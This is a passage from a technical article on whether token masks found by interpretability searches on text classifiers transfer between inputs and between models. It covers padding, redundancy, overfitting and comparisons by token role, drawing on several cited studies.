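One can measure this advantage by copying each input and replacing the kept words with synonyms, so that "superb" becomes "excellent" at the same position. If the classifier gives the original label to the full copy but not to the masked copy, the mask worked only for those exact words. Such a mask would probably fail on other inputs too, even those with evidence at the same positions.

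### An example with twenty positions

Suppose every review has twenty tokens, and half of the reviews are positive. In each review, exactly one token, such as "superb" or "dreadful", indicates the sentiment. It appears at a random position, and the other nineteen tokens are unrelated to the sentiment. The classifier labels every full review correctly, but if the sentiment token is masked, it always predicts "negative".

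One token is enough for any of these reviews. Strictly, the negative ones need none, since "negative" is the default label, but here the mask of each review keeps the position of its telling word so that all the masks have the same size. A mask borrowed from another review keeps the right position with a probability of 1/20. When it does, the label is right. When it does not, the classifier answers "negative", which is right half the time. The accuracy is therefore

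0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

A dataset mask that keeps k positions retains the telling word with probability k/20, so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5k/20. The mask must keep 18 positions to reach 95 percent accuracy.

| Mask | Positions kept | Positive reviews right | Negative reviews right | All reviews right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the review's own | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| borrowed | 1 | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
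| random | 1 | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| dataset | 1 | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| dataset | 10 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| dataset | 18 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| everything masked | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The classifier makes no mistakes on full reviews, so agreement is the same as accuracy here. The model needs one token if each review can have its own mask, but eighteen if all the reviews must share one. On the positive reviews alone, a dataset mask needs 19 positions to get 95 percent right. Two masks overlap by 0.05 positions on average, which is exactly the chance level, so Kuncheva's index averages 0. If the telling word were always at position 7, every mask in the table that keeps position 7 would score 100 percent, and the index would be 1.

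A mask must keep all twenty positions to preserve the classifier's decision on every input. This agrees with a theorem in Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, about sets of positions that preserve the label whatever fills the other positions. Such a set is irreducible if removing any position would break this guarantee. A single input can have an enormous number of irreducible sets, but only one irreducible set works for all inputs. It consists of every position where changing the token can change the label of at least one input. In the example, that includes all twenty positions, because changing "superb" to "dreadful" at any of them can change the label.

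The set is unique only because it has to work for every input. With a target of 95 percent, any 18 of the 20 positions do equally well, which gives 190 different dataset masks. If searches on two groups of reviews return different masks, that isn't evidence that the model behaves differently on the two groups.

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) study a noisy version of this artificial example in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*. Each input has L tokens. Positive inputs have a faint signal added to a few randomly placed tokens, and negative inputs are pure noise. A linear classifier with separate weights for each position can do the task only if the signal's strength grows in proportion to √L. For a simple attention layer, which can weight tokens by their content, growth in proportion to log L is enough. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies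 √L by ten but log L by only two. A transformer is well suited to finding evidence whose position varies between inputs, so poor mask transfer doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the model.

### Padding and unequal lengths

Padding makes late positions look unimportant. Suppose a classifier takes 64 tokens, only 5 percent of the texts are long enough to have a real token at position 50, and masking that token lowers the model's confidence by 0.3 on average. Averaged over all texts, the score for position 50 is 0.015. This error often shows up as an importance curve that falls as the share of texts that reach each position falls. A check is to average each position only over the texts that have a real token there, and print their number next to the score. Some models take padding on the left, which makes early positions look unimportant instead.

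Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) faced this question in *PoWER-BERT*, when they sped up BERT by dropping some of its vectors from layer to layer. One method kept the first positions of every input, to drop as much padding as possible. Another kept the same randomly chosen positions for every input, and a third used attention to choose positions for each input. In a test on film-review sentences, most layers kept 16 vectors.

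| Positions kept | Accuracy, all inputs | Accuracy, inputs over 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| the first ones | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| a fixed random choice | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| chosen for each input | 88.3% | 87.4% |

Goyal and colleagues explain that keeping the first positions fails on longer inputs because it drops important words. But the random choice lost even more accuracy, so longer inputs were harder for both fixed choices. Restricting the comparison to longer inputs widened the advantage of choosing positions for each input over the better fixed choice from 2.6 points to 3.7, which suggests that short, heavily padded inputs had made the fixed choices look better than they were. Goyal and colleagues also kept padding low by setting the input size close to a length that at most 1 percent of the inputs exceed, because with more padding it would have been easy to drop vectors without losing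 accuracy.

Padding also distorts the chance level for overlap. If two texts have 12 and 20 tokens and each mask keeps three, random masks share 3 × 3/20 = 0.45 positions on average, where 20 is the longer text's length. Using the padded length of 64 instead gives 0.14, so random masks would appear to overlap three times as much as expected by chance. The measure Φ has the same problem, because its denominator is calculated as if a mask could keep any position.

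When texts differ in length, the tester also has to decide how to treat positions past the end of the text the mask came from. If a mask from a 12-token text is applied to a 20-token text, leaving the last eight tokens in place makes transfer look good, and masking them makes it look bad. If a mask from a longer text is applied to a shorter one, some of the kept positions may lie past the end of the shorter text, so fewer than k tokens remain. Both problems can be detected by recording the number of real tokens left after masking. The cleanest fix is to compare only texts of equal length, as in step 2. For sentence pairs, the separator also has to be at the same position, because otherwise position 15 may belong to the first sentence in one pair and to the second in another.

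### Positions that move after deletion

If the search deletes tokens, the remaining tokens get new position numbers. In the twenty-position example, the last token left is always at position 1 of the shortened text. Recording these new numbers would make every mask appear to keep position 1, with perfect overlap and an index of 1, even though the informative words are at random positions. A strong concentration on the lowest numbers suggests this error, and recording each token's original position before the search starts prevents it.

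Recording masks by original position numbers keeps the record correct, but removing tokens still shifts the ones that remain, and this shift can change the output. Cho and colleagues avoid it by dropping image tokens without changing the order or position information of the rest. If the software allows it, one can run the same masks twice, once with the original position numbers and once with new ones. Both runs keep the same tokens, so any difference in agreement comes from the shift.

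### Averages that hide sharp needs

A common way to find important positions is to average the leave-one-out score at each position over all inputs. Suppose that in the positive reviews of the example, masking the telling word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.02, and masking any other word changes nothing. Each position holds the telling word in one review out of twenty, so each gets an average score of 0.96/20 = 0.048. Each prediction depends on a single word, but someone who saw only these equal averages could easily conclude that the model relies a little on every word in a review.

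A model for which every word in every review had a score of 0.048 would produce the same profile. Sorting the scores within each review from highest to lowest before averaging can distinguish the two. In the example, the sorted profile starts at 0.96 and then drops to zero, while for the other model it stays at 0.048. Goyal and colleagues also sort this way when their method learns how many vectors each layer should keep, because the most important vectors can be at any position. Sorted noise also gives a falling curve, so only a steep drop is informative.

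The average shows whether a position matters across the dataset, but using it to infer how many tokens a single input needs is misleading.

### A high score from the most common label

Transfer accuracy can be high simply because most inputs have the default label. If 90 percent of the reviews in the example were negative, a borrowed one-token mask would be right on 90.5 percent of all the reviews, and a dataset mask would need 10 positions instead of 18 to reach 95 percent. If 95 percent of the reviews were negative, the dataset mask would need no positions. Only the share of negative reviews changes here, while the classifier and the placement of the telling words stay the same. Measuring agreement with the model's predictions on the full inputs has the same problem, because the model gives most of those inputs the default label too.

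The problem is visible when the all-masked input scores almost as well as the borrowed mask, here 90 percent against 90.5. Reporting each label separately shows it directly, since only 5 percent of the positive reviews keep their label. Averaging the two labels' results with equal weight again gives 52.5 percent, whatever the mix of positive and negative reviews.

Research on where people look uses a related correction. A standard score called AUC measures how often a map gives a higher value to a spot where people looked than to a random spot. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains that a map marking only the centre scores high on AUC. The shuffled version takes its comparison spots from where people looked in other pictures. Those spots are also mostly near the centre, so the centre map's score falls to 0.5, the chance level. But shuffled AUC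 also penalizes a model for correctly predicting that people tend to look at the centre. Similarly, the drop from a dataset mask's raw score to its corrected score partly reflects real information about the data, so it is best to report both.

### A mask tested on the inputs it was fitted to

A dataset mask scores higher on the inputs used to find it than on new inputs. If the search uses 200 reviews from the example, 100 of them positive, each position holds the telling word in five positive reviews on average, but by chance some positions hold it in eight or nine and others in two or three. A search for the best five positions picks those with the highest counts, which together cover about 38 of the 100 positive reviews, so the accuracy on these 200 reviews is about 69 percent. On new reviews, the same mask covers only 25 percent of the positive ones, for an accuracy of 62.5 percent, no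 better than any other five positions.

A mask that is overfitted to the search inputs will be less accurate on fresh ones, which can be checked by splitting the data before searching. Using more search inputs also reduces overfitting. With 20,000 reviews, accuracy on the search inputs would be only about 63 percent. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* seems to use the same ImageNet validation images to choose positions and plot the results, but this should make little difference with 50,000 images and only 32 positions.

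A random split is not enough if the data contain near-copies, such as reviews written from the same template. Cho and colleagues searched with 30,273 questions generated by a language model and tested on 2,226 benchmark questions, both about the same 900 pictures. Because some generated questions could be about the same thing as the test questions, they removed those generated questions, repeated the search and compared the results. For texts, one can keep all reviews from one template in the same half.

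Trying a thousand masks from other inputs and reporting the one that transfers best is another way to fit a mask to the test inputs. The selected mask has to be scored on new inputs to measure reliably how well it transfers.

### Several good masks for the same input

Masks from different inputs can overlap little even when the same positions would work on all of them. Suppose every review has a word of praise at positions 3, 9 and 15, and any one of them is enough. If small differences in the scores decide which one a mask keeps, two masks keep the same position a third of the time. Kuncheva's index then averages 0.30, which counts as poor on the scale of Nogueira and colleagues. Every mask still works on every review, so low overlap combined with high transfer is a sign of redundancy.

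The number of equally good sets can be huge. If a classifier answers "positive" whenever at least ten of twenty words are favourable, a review with twenty favourable words has 184,756 irreducible sets of ten. Two sets picked at random share five positions on average, which is the chance level, so the index averages 0 even though a mask found on one such review always works on another.

Redundancy can also make transfer fail. Suppose the first review has words of praise at positions 3 and 9, and the second at positions 9 and 15. If the search keeps only position 3 for the first and position 15 for the second, neither mask works on the other review. A mask that keeps position 9 works on both, and further rounds of elimination on each review would find it. One can also search the two reviews together, masking at each step the position whose removal least hurts the prediction on the worse-off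 review. If a small joint mask exists, transfer was low because the separate searches returned different masks when several would have worked.

It is less clear how often real inputs have several good masks. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90 percent of an older image classifier's confidence. It reports an average of about two such sets per picture when the sets may not share a patch, and about five when they may share one. But its own breakdown gives 79 percent of the pictures only one set when no sharing is allowed, which would put the average nearer to 1.2. Either way, some pictures have several such sets, and their masks can differ simply because of the search.

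A useful check is to run the search twice on the *same* input, breaking near-ties at random, and measure how much the two results overlap. In the example with praise at positions 3, 9 and 15, two runs on one review agree only a third of the time, as often as runs on two different reviews, so the low overlap between reviews is not evidence that the needed positions changed. If two runs on one input agree 95 percent of the time while runs on different inputs agree only at the chance level, this kind of redundancy is unlikely to explain the low overlap between inputs.

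## Where positions are shared, where they move, and what to compare instead

In ordinary sentences, the tokens a classifier needs are in different places from one input to the next. The most direct evidence comes from Goyal and colleagues, who kept the same number of BERT's vectors under three rules: the first positions, a fixed random selection, or positions chosen separately for each input. On film-review sentences, choosing positions for each input was 2.6 points more accurate than the better of the two fixed rules, and 3.7 points more accurate on inputs longer than 16 tokens.

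A lead of three or four points may seem small next to the gap in the artificial example with one telling word among twenty. There, a dataset mask that keeps a quarter of the positions gets 62.5 percent of the reviews right, while each review's own mask gets them all right. Most layers here also kept a quarter of the positions, 16 of 64, but the gap is narrower, both because real sentences are more redundant and because of how the comparison was designed.

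### Why the gap understates the movement

Goyal and colleagues remove vectors inside the network rather than tokens from the input. To choose positions for a particular sentence, they score each position j by the attention it receives:

s_j = Σ_h Σ_i a_ij

Here a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, and the first sum runs over the layer's 12 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. The method keeps the vectors with the highest scores.

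The removal comes after the layer's attention step. In this comparison, the first layer kept all 64 vectors, the second kept 32 and most later ones kept 16. Every vector therefore went through two attention steps over the whole sentence before any were removed. The summary token, which supplies the label, always stays. Even if a fixed choice drops the vector at "superb", the summary token's vector may already contain information about the word.

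Keeping 16 of 64 positions at random retains only about six tokens of a 25-token sentence, and the other kept vectors are padding. The classifier still got 83.4 percent of the longer inputs right with random positions, which would make more sense if those six vectors also carry information about the other 19 tokens.

Two measurements in the same study support this explanation. The vectors of a sentence become more similar to each other from layer to layer, as expected if they increasingly carry the same information. Goyal and colleagues also removed a single vector at a single layer and measured the mutual information between the labels predicted with and without it. The maximum is about ln 2, or 0.69, because the two labels are about equally common. Removing a high-scoring vector reduced the mutual information most, but in later layers even fairly high-scoring vectors could be removed with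 little effect.

They also show two 12-token sentences in which the two vectors left in the last layers are enough for the right label. These vectors have absorbed content from words the model dropped earlier, so they do not count as a sufficient set of two tokens. Applying the same three rules to the input tokens, before any attention, would be a cleaner test of positions, and the gap would probably be wider.

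Goyal and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained every variant in their comparison of the three rules. Their full method fine-tunes BERT, learns how many vectors each layer should keep, and then trains the model again with the rest removed.

If the models were trained with positions removed, one with fixed positions could have learned to move important content into the positions that stay, which would narrow the gap further. If they were not, the removal disrupted models that weren't trained for it. Choosing positions by attention probably disrupts a model least, so part of the lead of attention-based selection could come from that rather than from important words changing position between inputs. The full method reached 92.1 percent on the test set, well above the 88.3 percent in this comparison, but it also learned how many vectors to keep, so the difference doesn't show whether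 the compared models were trained with removal.

### What it takes to find evidence that moves

The mathematical model of Barnfield and colleagues shows why a classifier can handle moving evidence easily even though no fixed set of positions works. Each input has L tokens, and the vector of token j is

x_j = θ·v_j·ξ + z_j

The noise z_j has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The signal ξ is a fixed vector of length 1, and θ is its strength. In a positive input, v_j is 1 at R positions, which vary from input to input, and 0 elsewhere. In a negative input, v_j is 0 everywhere. An example is a CT scan cut into patches, any of which may contain a faint lesion.

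The positions don't have to be equally likely, but the signal must not strongly favour a few of them. If p_j is the probability that position j carries the signal, the square root of Σ p_j² must be at most on the order of R/√L. Equal probabilities satisfy this condition, but a single signal that is always at position 7 violates it because the sum is then 1 for any input length.

Suppose a linear classifier averages all the token vectors. Along ξ, the signal adds θR/L to the average, and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√L, so the signal-to-noise ratio is θR/√L. Giving each position its own weights doesn't solve the problem, because no position should get much more weight than the others. If the ratio goes to zero as inputs get longer, both kinds of linear classifier end up no better than always giving the more common label. With R fixed, θ has to grow faster than √L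 for their errors to vanish.

An attention layer can instead put most of its weight on the token that best matches ξ. It then must distinguish that token from the largest of about L noise values, which is roughly √(2 ln L). Barnfield and colleagues prove that the error can vanish if θ exceeds this value by a constant factor, an even weaker requirement than growth in proportion to log L. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises √(2 ln L) only from 3.0 to 4.3.

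Suppose each input has 10,000 tokens, half of the inputs are positive, and each positive input contains one signal of strength 8. The best classifier that averages the tokens is wrong about 48 percent of the time. An attention layer can come close to the rule "answer positive if any token's component along ξ is greater than 5", which is wrong about 0.2 percent of the time. If the signal were always at position 7, a linear classifier could use that position alone and be wrong about 0.003 percent of the time, whatever the length of the input.

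The softmax in the attention layer is essential because it divides a fixed total weight among the tokens. If each token's weight depended on that token alone, the many noise tokens would together overwhelm the signal, and the required signal strength would again grow like √L.

Training can also find suitable weights. With enough training examples, two gradient steps partly align the layer's query (the vector it compares with every token) with ξ. With badly chosen learning rates, however, the query can end up pointing away from the signal.

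The signal in this model is the same vector wherever it appears, and its meaning doesn't depend on the tokens around it. This assumption fits a word like "superb" better than a phrase like "never dull", so the theory covers signals that change position but not signals whose meaning changes with context.

### Image codes that keep their roles

The picture codes in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* are the opposite case. The tokenizer (a model that turns pictures into codes and back) describes each picture with 32 codes. Each code has 4,096 possible values and so takes 12 bits, which makes 384 bits per picture.

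To find the important positions, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier with separate weights for each position, to identify the object in the picture. They masked random positions during training so that the probe could handle missing ones. They then ran the greedy search for a dataset mask on the validation set and trained a new probe after each removal.

They ran the test in two versions. One used the detailed vectors from the encoder's last layer, and the other used the codes.

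| Version | Most important positions, in order |
|---|---|
| encoder vectors | 11, 12, 4, 24 |
| codes | 4, 11, 18, 12 |

Positions 4, 11 and 12 are in both lists. Two random sets of four positions among 32 share half a position on average, and they share three or more about 0.3 percent of the time. Kuncheva's index for the two lists is 0.71. The two versions are not independent, because the codes come from the same encoder and the same pictures, but the overlap shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on rounding the vectors to codes.

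Both rankings are for the whole dataset, and nobody compared masks found on individual pictures, so this does not yet test mask transfer. Because a new probe was trained in every round, the rankings also describe where the information about the class lies rather than what one fixed classifier needs. No single code holds much of that information, and a classifier that used one position at a time did poorly.

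Other experiments in the study give more direct evidence that positions have fixed roles. The researchers divided pictures into groups, such as those with blurred and sharp backgrounds, and compared the groups' average code vectors at each position. For several divisions, the groups differed strongly at only a few positions. The researchers also tried all 4,096 values at one position and looked at the value that changed the picture most. Most of these changes affected the attribute that the first test had linked to that position.

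Copying a code from one picture to the same position in another reliably transferred background blur, lighting and sharpness, even between unrelated pictures, but it transferred an animal's pose only to a limited extent. Such copying could not work for general attributes if each code's role changed from picture to picture.

The order of the codes doesn't follow the layout of the picture. Training the encoder and decoder together determines what each position holds, and a plausible reason for the fixed roles is that the decoder can rebuild pictures more easily if a position always holds the same kind of information. Having 32 fixed positions is not enough to produce these roles, since a version of the tokenizer with continuous vectors instead of codes didn't show the same strong link between position and meaning. Ordinary image tokenizers arrange their codes in a grid, so a position always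 refers to the same part of the picture, but the object that decides the label can be in any part.

Forms and templates also give positions fixed roles. If every hospital record lists age, blood pressure and temperature in that order, with one token each, position 2 always holds the blood pressure, and a mask that keeps it has a good chance of transferring to other records. A patient's name at the start of the record could break this alignment. If one name takes three word pieces and another takes one, every later field shifts by two positions, although the form is the same.

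### Comparing what the tokens are

When the important positions differ between inputs, one can compare the surviving tokens themselves. Carter and colleagues collected sufficient sets from many inputs that had received the same decision and grouped them with DBSCAN. This clustering algorithm needs only a distance between each pair of sets, and the choice of distance determines which sets count as similar. DBSCAN can leave a set ungrouped if it has too few close neighbours.

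| Data | Distance between two sets | What the distance ignores |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | edit distance: how many letters to insert, delete or change to turn one into the other | place in the full sequence |
| beer reviews | Jaccard distance: share of their combined words that the sets do not have in common | position and order |
| handwritten digits | energy distance: how far apart the sets' pixels are | brightness of the pixels |

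For one DNA-binding protein, the two most common sufficient sets were GCTGAGTCAT, found 197 times, and ATGACTCAGC, found 185 times. These are *reverse complements*. The two strands of DNA run in opposite directions and pair A with T and C with G, so a site that reads GCTGAGTCAT on one strand reads ATGACTCAGC on the other. The nearly equal counts are consistent with the site being about equally likely to be on either strand.

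The clustering put both sequences in the same group partly because the middle of the first sequence, TGAGTCA, differs from its reverse complement, TGACTCA, in only one letter. Edit distance would separate many other patterns from their reverse complements. A better distance for DNA would compare one sequence with both the other sequence and the other's reverse complement, and take the smaller result.

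Comparing positions would have missed this pattern almost entirely. The network has 128 pattern detectors, each of which scans the 101 letters through a window of 24 and passes on only its strongest response, so the later layers don't receive the location of the match. A ten-letter pattern can start at 92 places. If all were equally likely, two inputs would have the pattern at the same place only about 1 percent of the time. A mask borrowed from one input would then nearly always fail on the other, even though the network responds to the same ten letters in both.

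In the beer reviews, the groups consisted of recognisable phrases. One group of sets for a positive aroma rating included "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "pineapple grapefruit pineapple", and another centred on "creme brulee". The Jaccard distance between the first two sets is 1/3, because they share two of their three distinct words.

Under this distance, synonyms are as far apart as unrelated words. "Superb" and "wonderful" have the maximum distance of 1, as do "superb" and "camera". In the negative reviews, "awful" and "vomit" ended up in different groups although both express disgust or strong dislike. A distance based on word vectors would put synonyms closer together. It might also put opposites like "superb" and "dreadful" closer together, because they occur in similar sentences, but this matters less if one clusters the sets for each label separately.

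The distance for handwritten digits is useful when positions shift only a little. If A and A′ are random members of the first set and B and B′ are random members of the second, it is

D = 2·E|A − B| − E|A − A′| − E|B − B′|

where E is the average and the bars denote distance. One could use the same formula for positions in a text. For the sets {3} and {4}, D is 2, and for {3} and {15} it is 24. Kuncheva's index treats both pairs as complete misses, so it would overlook a tendency for the deciding words to be near the end of a review but rarely in exactly the same position.

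Clusters need a baseline, as overlaps do, because common words will produce some groups even if the sets are random. One can draw random sets of the same sizes from the same inputs, cluster them with the same settings, and check whether the real sets form tighter or larger groups.

### Comparing what the tokens do

Comparing positions or words doesn't show that "superb" in one review plays the same role as "wonderful" in another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) offers a solution to a similar problem in research on the inner workings of language models, and this solution could be adapted for masks. A *circuit* is a small part of a model's internal connections that is enough to carry out a certain task, much as a sufficient set is enough for a decision.

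Automatic methods for finding circuits usually add up a connection's importance over all positions, so a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can appear unimportant. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2's connections on one task twice, once with this cancellation and once without. The two lists of the top 1 percent differed in 17.1 percent of their entries, compared with 3.9 percent when the same method ranked connections on different samples of the data.

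Keeping positions separate is simple if every input follows one template, because each position has the same meaning in every example. One such template is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model must continue with a later year. Other datasets are only partly aligned. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found by hand that five single-token roles, including the first and second mention of John, were enough to describe a circuit for such sentences across several templates.

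Haklay and colleagues generalise this with a *schema*, a list of roles that divides every input into labelled spans. The one-word "War" in one sentence and the two-word "Black Plague" in another both get the label "Subject". They add up the scores of all connections between two spans and average the totals over the examples, so that they can compare inputs of different lengths.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and applied the schemas. It worked better when it received a mask showing which tokens strongly affected the model under study. In the task about years, both the schema it wrote with the mask and one written by people separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits into one span, although the answer must exceed the last two.

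Circuits that used the schemas to separate positions matched the full model's output about as often as ordinary circuits with many more connections. Schemas made with the mask did about as well as those written by people. These results come from three tasks with two text-generating models, GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, so they give a reason to try the approach on classifiers but don't show that it works there.

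For masks, the procedure could look like this:

1. Write a schema using only the search inputs, and use it to label the spans of every test input.
2. Run greedy elimination on one test input and record the roles of the surviving tokens.
3. In another test input, keep the tokens with those roles and mask the rest.
4. Compare the agreement with that of a mask borrowed by position, and with random spans that keep as many tokens.

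If masks transfer between inputs by token role but not by position, the classifier needs the same kind of token in each input, though its position varies. In the artificial example with twenty positions, keeping the one adjective in each review would preserve every decision, while keeping the position where another review has its adjective works no better than chance.

Role definitions must not depend on knowing the answer. If a role is defined as "the word that reveals the verdict", assigning it already requires solving the classification task. Roles such as "adjective" or "subject of the sentence" are safer. Importance masks can help to write the schema, as they did for circuits, but they should come only from the search inputs, because a schema fitted to the test inputs would overstate transfer. Spans also vary in length, so a role can keep one token in one input and five in another. The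 random spans in step 4 are meant to correct for this.

A more basic limit is that a schema requires the same spans in the same order in every input. "A superb film, truly wonderful" and "truly wonderful, a superb film" would need different schemas. Order matters for circuits because information flows from earlier tokens to later ones. A test of masks could match roles in any order, but some free-text reviews would still lack some of the roles.

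### Whether a sufficient set works in another model

Two studies instead compared different models on the same inputs, and their results seem to disagree. Feng and colleagues found that a second model gave 81.3 percent of the shortened SNLI inputs the same label as the first. Carter and colleagues found that sufficient sets from one model were typically insufficient for another. They compared a recurrent network with a convolutional one (which responds to short runs of words) on beer reviews, and two types of network on handwritten digits.

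The models in each pair performed about equally well. On the beer reviews, the correlation between predicted and true aroma ratings was 0.756 for the recurrent network and 0.741 for the convolutional one. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

| | SNLI remainders | Beer-review sets |
|---|---|---|
| Text left intact | the whole premise | only the words in the set |
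| Removed words | deleted | replaced with an average word vector |
| Test for the second model | same label out of three | predicted rating of at least 0.85 |

The criterion probably accounts for part of the difference. Carter and colleagues restore words only until the first model reaches the threshold, so many sets barely pass. If a second model agrees with the first on average, but its output is slightly higher on some sets and slightly lower on others, about half of the sets that barely passed would fail. An SNLI label's probability can vary more without changing the prediction. The model's confidence on the remainder "dancing" was 0.706, and a label with that probability would still be the most likely one after a considerable drop.

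But a strict threshold cannot be the whole explanation. In the earlier experiment with small photographs, the other networks did not have to reach a threshold, and even a separately trained copy of the original design failed on most of the pixel sets.

Those pixel sets also resemble the beer-review sets in that nearly all of the input was missing. The SNLI models still received the complete premise, along with a hypothesis that was very short but otherwise an ordinary sequence of words. With the beer reviews, the second model received a few real words among hundreds of average vectors. Each network had also learned its own word vectors, so the average vector differed between the two models. Models that agree on complete texts can easily give different outputs on such unfamiliar inputs.

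The data may matter too, because two models trained on the same SNLI pairs can learn the same shortcuts from words to labels, while beer reviews offer more ways to predict the label. When Carter and colleagues clustered the sets from both networks together, "delicious" appeared 56 times and "very nice" 23 times, always from the convolutional network. In a cluster built around "complex aroma", 70 percent of the sets came from the recurrent network. They conclude that the convolutional network is worse at distinguishing praise for the aroma from praise for the taste or appearance. This points to a difference in what the models learned, which a looser criterion would not remove.

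One could separate these explanations by checking whether the second model still classifies the beer-review sets as positive, and by repeating the SNLI test with the premise masked as well. Feng and colleagues also shortened single texts, including film reviews, but report transfer between models only for SNLI. Running the shortened film reviews through a second classifier would show whether the intact premise was responsible for the 81.3 percent.

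Both experiments should also include a copy of the first model trained with a different random seed. If sets fail on the copy as often as on a model of another design, the failures more likely come from the strict threshold, the unfamiliar inputs or chance differences in training than from the difference between the designs.
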